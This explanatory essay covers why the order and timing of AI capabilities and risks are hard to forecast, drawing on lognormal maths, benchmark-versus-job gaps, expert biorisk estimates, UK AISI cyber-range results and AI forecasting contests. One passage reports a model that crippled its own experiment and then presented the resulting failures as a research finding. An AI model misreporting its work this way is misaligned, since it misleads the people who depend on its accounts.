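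The same correction would make forecasts from AI companies worse, because their leaders have predicted advances somewhat too early. Todd's rule is to expect a product promised in six months to arrive in 6 to 18 months. The dates in *AI 2027* also needed to move later when events were running at 70–90% of its pace, although its creators now think AI is speeding up research sooner than in their scenario.

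Forecasts of harm should move much less. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow through 2030 and 5% if it is rapid. Someone who raises their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40% should therefore raise their estimate of the overall risk from 1.8% to 2.6%. A larger change would require new evidence about how dangerous rapid progress is, and no forecaster has a track record on that question yet.

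## Why is it hard to tell which capabilities and risks will arrive first?

Preparing for new technology often depends more on the order of events than on their exact dates. A health ministry, for example, would like to know whether AI will help people make vaccines much faster before it helps anyone make a pathogen. When each expected date could be wrong by many years, the order is much less certain than a list of those dates suggests.

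### How often the later event comes first

Suppose forecasters give event A a median waiting time of 4 years and event B a median of 7, and that both waiting times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This shape suits waiting times because they can't be negative but can be very long. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.8, A has an 80% chance of arriving between 1.4 and 11 years from now, and B between 2.5 and 19.5.

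A spread of 0.8 is realistic. It is almost exactly the spread implied by the AGI forecast of LEAP's experts, which has quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065, assuming AGI arrives this century.

B comes first when the logarithm of its waiting time is the smaller of the two. The difference between the logarithms also follows a bell curve. Its average is ln(7/4), or 0.56, and its standard deviation is σ√(2(1−ρ)), where σ is the spread and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the logarithms. The chance that B comes first is therefore

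Φ( −ln(7/4) / (σ√(2(1−ρ))) )

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the events are independent, the standard deviation is 1.13, x is −0.49, and B comes first about 31% of the time.

| Spread of each date | Correlation | Chance that B comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 6% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 16% |

The order of two events is easier to predict when their dates are correlated, because a shared cause, such as cheaper computer chips, can bring both dates forward without changing which comes first. Forecasters may therefore know the order of two closely related events fairly well while having little idea when either will happen. The order is harder to predict for unrelated events, such as an AI milestone and a quantum one, because either date can shift without the other.

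Uncertainty about the order grows quickly with the number of events. Ten events form 45 pairs and can occur in more than 3.6 million orders. If their medians are 3, 4, 5 and so on up to 12 years, with a spread of 0.8 and no correlation, an average of about 15 of the 45 pairs will occur in the wrong order. A random ordering would have an average of 22.5 pairs wrong. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair would still leave about 12 wrong.

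With no correlation, the event at the top of the list has about a one-in-three chance of coming first. The whole list has less than a 5% chance of being in the right order, because there is only about a 5% chance of correctly ordering even five separate pairs of neighbours (first and second, third and fourth, and so on).

### Hard for people, easy for AI

People tend to judge how soon AI will manage a task by how hard they find it themselves, which is often misleading. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, while several leading models still failed to count the coffee mugs in a picture when no steam was rising from the mugs.

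The mugs come from a test described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers tried each question six times on 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each. Visual mistakes made up 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

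The test exaggerates how often AI fails at simple things, because its writers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. The questions weren't trivial for people either. One person working alone answered 91% of the original versions correctly, which is lower than the best models' scores.

The kinds of question that people found easier tended to be harder for AI. On the starting set of questions, people did worst on mathematics and step-by-step procedures (76%) and best on vision (84%). On the final set, models scored 98% on mathematics and procedures and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower kinds of question, the correlation between human and AI accuracy was −0.64.

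Progress has generally been fastest where a computer can check the answer, but ease of checking does not fully predict the order. For example, AI has not progressed equally at counting the mugs in a picture and at adding numbers, though the answers are equally easy to check. Physical work seems further behind, judging by the Metaculus forecast for household robots, and discussions of AGI often leave it out. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but its definition covers only intellectual tasks that people do on a computer.

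The order also differs between companies. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. A weakness can also disappear quickly. In six months, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*.

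### High test scores and rejected work

A model that passes a test may still be months or years from doing the related job. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The company also said the model handled the most demanding professional work with unmatched judgment.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from their work at Epoch and graded the results as they would a colleague's. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its test runs could not produce an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

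An AI that scores 65% may be less than two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because the missing third may be the hardest part. No model met the standard in the November round either, but Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard tests. Anyone relying on that index would have predicted that the two models would be about equally useful at Epoch.

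Low scores can be just as misleading about timing. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A forecaster who saw the first score could easily have predicted that AI would become capable of freelance work long after research mathematics, but the gap may turn out to be only a year or two.

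Employers also tend to hand over a task only when AI does it well enough, so the effects can be abrupt. Hong and colleagues dropped one simple chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Until AI could do the task that reliably, a steadily rising score would have had little visible effect on anyone's job.

### Why harm can come in a different order from capability

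A dangerous capability leads to deliberate harm only if someone can get hold of it, wants to misuse it and faces defences too weak to stop them. Accidents can happen without anyone intending harm, but only if the system is in use somewhere a mistake can do damage.

A harm that needs several things can't happen until the last of them is in place. Suppose one harm needs a capable AI model, an automated laboratory and a supplier that doesn't check its orders, each with a median arrival time of 4 years. If these are independent, with the same spread of 0.8, the median time until all three are in place is 7.7 years. Now suppose another harm can happen in any of three ways, each with a median of 7 years. Under the same assumptions, the median time until the first of them happens is only 3.6 years. The second harm would probably come first, even though each of its causes has a later median date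 than anything the first harm needs.

A lack of laboratory skill may be one of the things delaying new capabilities and risks in biology. NTI's *Risky Business*, a scan of work that combines AI and biology, notes that remote-controlled "cloud labs" are reducing the need for years of hands-on training. It suggests that fully automated AI-driven research could be possible within a decade. A forecast for AI models alone doesn't cover how quickly laboratory work will be automated.

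Companies can put safeguards around a model they run themselves, but have much less control over one that people can download. Mantell and Stewart report that the best downloadable models score about as well on cybersecurity as the best private models did six or seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a dangerous skill could be available without company safeguards about half a year after it first appears. Defenders would get the skill too, and could use those months to repair their systems.

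Which risk arrives first can depend more on the strength of defences than on which capability arrives first. For example, one capability might arrive in a year and, because defences are good, have a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year after that. Another might arrive two years later but, with weaker defences, have a 40% chance each year. The later capability would then have about an 82% chance of causing a disaster before the earlier one does. A forecast based only on when the capabilities arrive would put the risks in the opposite order.

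### The biological threshold that fell early

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) studied this gap between capability and harm in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 leading general forecasters, how likely a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was in 2028. The participants then answered again for 13 scenarios in which large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) had reached a particular level of capability by early 2026. They also estimated how much various safeguards would help.

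| Scenario | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of experts on a virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% |

The virology test measures how well someone can troubleshoot experiments. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five expert teams on it until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute thinks AI had probably reached another of the risky levels too.

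Someone who accepts the medians should therefore have raised their estimate of the yearly risk fivefold almost at once. At 1.5% a year, the risk over ten years would be about 14%, compared with 3% at the original rate. No such epidemic has followed, but this is only weak evidence against the higher estimate, since even at 1.5% most years would pass without one.

There are good reasons to doubt the full fivefold rise. Participants were imagining a world in which AI passed the test years earlier than they had forecast, and they may have assumed that it would be advanced in many other ways. They had also never seen a model reach this level. The experts knew that solving problems on paper is different from growing a virus, but they had little evidence of how much the difference mattered.

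In 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to LLMs improves people's practical laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

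They also thought that if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful, the chance of an outbreak would double. The earlier experts had linked a larger rise to the written test, even though a laboratory trial is much closer to the real danger. The two groups may have started from different estimates, so their answers don't strictly conflict, but the earlier experts seem to have given the written test too much weight.

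The median expert in the original study predicted that protecting AI models and requiring screening of DNA orders and customers would bring the risk most of the way back to its original level. Whether a disaster from AI-assisted biology is likely to come before other disasters may therefore depend on rules that governments are still writing.

### Test networks beaten within a year

Cyber capability is easier to observe because testers can let a model attempt an entire attack on a simulated network. At the start of 2026, no model had completed such an attack on any of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks listed here.

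| Simulated network | First solved in 2026 | Model and result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: a small, weakly defended company | April | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system | Later in the year | A newer version of the same model, 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: a well-defended company with no planted way in | November | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |

The first two results come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, whose title gives the newer version's score on The Last Ones. The third comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

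The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the network to hold "a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Twelve successes in twelve attempts could happen fairly easily if the true success rate were 80%, but would be very unlikely if it were 50%.

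Real attacks would be harder. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. These are all serious limitations on using the result to predict real harm. They explain much less about why one generation of models failed completely and the next nearly always succeeded, although the head start may have widened the gap.

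Experts can disagree about whether a capability has arrived even after testing it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model could threaten real systems but could not successfully attack "fully hardened" targets. The institute then found that the model could break into a network with strong defences. Both findings may be right, since "hardened" has no single standard. Its meaning matters because OpenAI uses the word to define the "Critical" level of cyber risk, and before releasing Astra the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

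The cyber and biological results raise different problems for forecasters, who cannot predict the date of a disaster from either. A cyber security test can closely resemble the real task and still become obsolete within months. In biology, a model may pass a written test years early while the practical obstacles hardly change.

### Warnings and changing definitions

A good warning can turn out to be wrong because people act on it. After the Zero Energy result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. If many do, serious damage may be delayed or prevented, and the original warning will look exaggerated.

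Warnings can also change the order of later events. If a major cyberattack led governments to require strict controls on all powerful AI models, those controls could delay biological misuse by years. Governments might instead spend their limited money and staff on network security and postpone DNA screening, which would make biological misuse more likely to come next. A forecaster would have to predict how governments will respond as well as how the technology will develop.

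Which event comes first also depends on how the events are defined. By Mollick's definition, AGI had almost arrived in November 2026, but LEAP's definition is much stricter, so AGI could come before a given disaster by one definition and after it by the other. In the example with events A and B, a stricter definition that moved A's median from 4 years to 6 would raise the chance that B comes first from 31% to 45%, without any change in technology.

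Risk categories also change over time, as the World Economic Forum's have. Forecasters can reduce this problem by describing a specific event, such as an attack that cuts power to a million homes for a day, rather than naming a category.

### Conditional questions, early signs and frequent updates

Forecasters can use the link between two events by asking conditional questions. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.5, and A happens in year 2. If B has not happened by then, its median arrival date moves from year 7 to about year 5.4. A panel that had worked this out in advance could update its forecast the same day, instead of waiting a year for the next survey.

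Such questions help forecasters decide what to watch, but forecasters still have to judge how strong the link is. The link may also come from a common cause, as it may in forecasts of catastrophe under rapid progress. If so, preventing A would not delay B.

Earlier indicators leave more time to respond but are less relevant to the actual risk. A written virology test can give years of notice but is a poor guide to practical skill. A laboratory trial is a better guide but leaves less time, and an actual attempt to make a pathogen leaves almost none. It makes sense to agree beforehand on modest, cheap precautions for the early signs and stronger measures for the later ones. OpenAI's risk levels work partly this way, although a company that sets its own threshold also decides how to interpret it.

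Forecasts need frequent updates because the evidence can change in months. Someone who reviewed cyber capability each March would have seen no model beat a simulated company network by March 2026, and at the next review would find that models had beaten both a weak network and a strong one. Updating helps most when new evidence narrows the range of dates. In the example, halving the spread of both dates cuts the chance of a reversed order from 31% to 16%. Updating doesn't help if forecasters merely follow the latest headline, because their dates would change more without becoming more accurate.

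### AI forecasters

AI may make it much cheaper to update forecasts often. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove the teams are equal, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

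The AI team's deficit shrank abruptly, from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 by spring 2026. It had grown from 8.9 points in late 2024, so the team had seemed to be falling further behind. In August 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later he thought they were close (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has a stake in the subject, but Wilson's results support his view.

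Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, recalls that people who extended the longer trend had predicted that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Extending that trend proved more accurate than relying on a few recent contests, although nobody could have been sure of that in mid-2025.

AI forecasters have an advantage in questions about order. An AI system could compare all 45 pairs from a list of ten events every day, a task that would soon bore a person. Researchers could then look for contradictions, such as forecasts that A will probably precede B, B will probably precede C, and C will almost certainly precede A. This would expose some careless forecasts, though consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

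AI systems are still weak at conditional forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Alexander. The specialists he spoke to in November expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions. AI systems, like people, also have difficulty forecasting AI itself. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

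Forecasters who do well on short-term questions may not do well on ten-year ones, partly because small errors grow over time. Suppose one forecaster thinks an AI capability doubles every four months and another thinks it doubles every seven. After three months their forecasts differ by 25%, and either could pass as accurate. After ten years they differ by a factor of more than 7,000. Forecasters can also get many short-term questions right by predicting little change before the deadline, which works poorly over a decade.

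Forecasters also learn much less from ten-year questions than from short ones. In ten years, a forecaster can get 40 rounds of results from three-month questions, but only one from a ten-year question. Researchers cannot easily test a current AI system on old ten-year questions, because its training data probably contain the answers. They could use an older model trained only on data up to 2016, but it would be a far weaker forecaster.

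Asking many ten-year questions at once only partly solves the problem. A hundred forecasts about AI in 2036 may all depend on whether progress continues at its present pace, so they could all be wrong for the same reason. Using many AI systems might not help much either if they learned from similar data and share the same assumptions. In the XPT, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost no help in judging which of their long-range views to trust, and there is no comparable evidence yet for AI forecasters. The first ten-year forecasts from today's systems can be scored in 2036.
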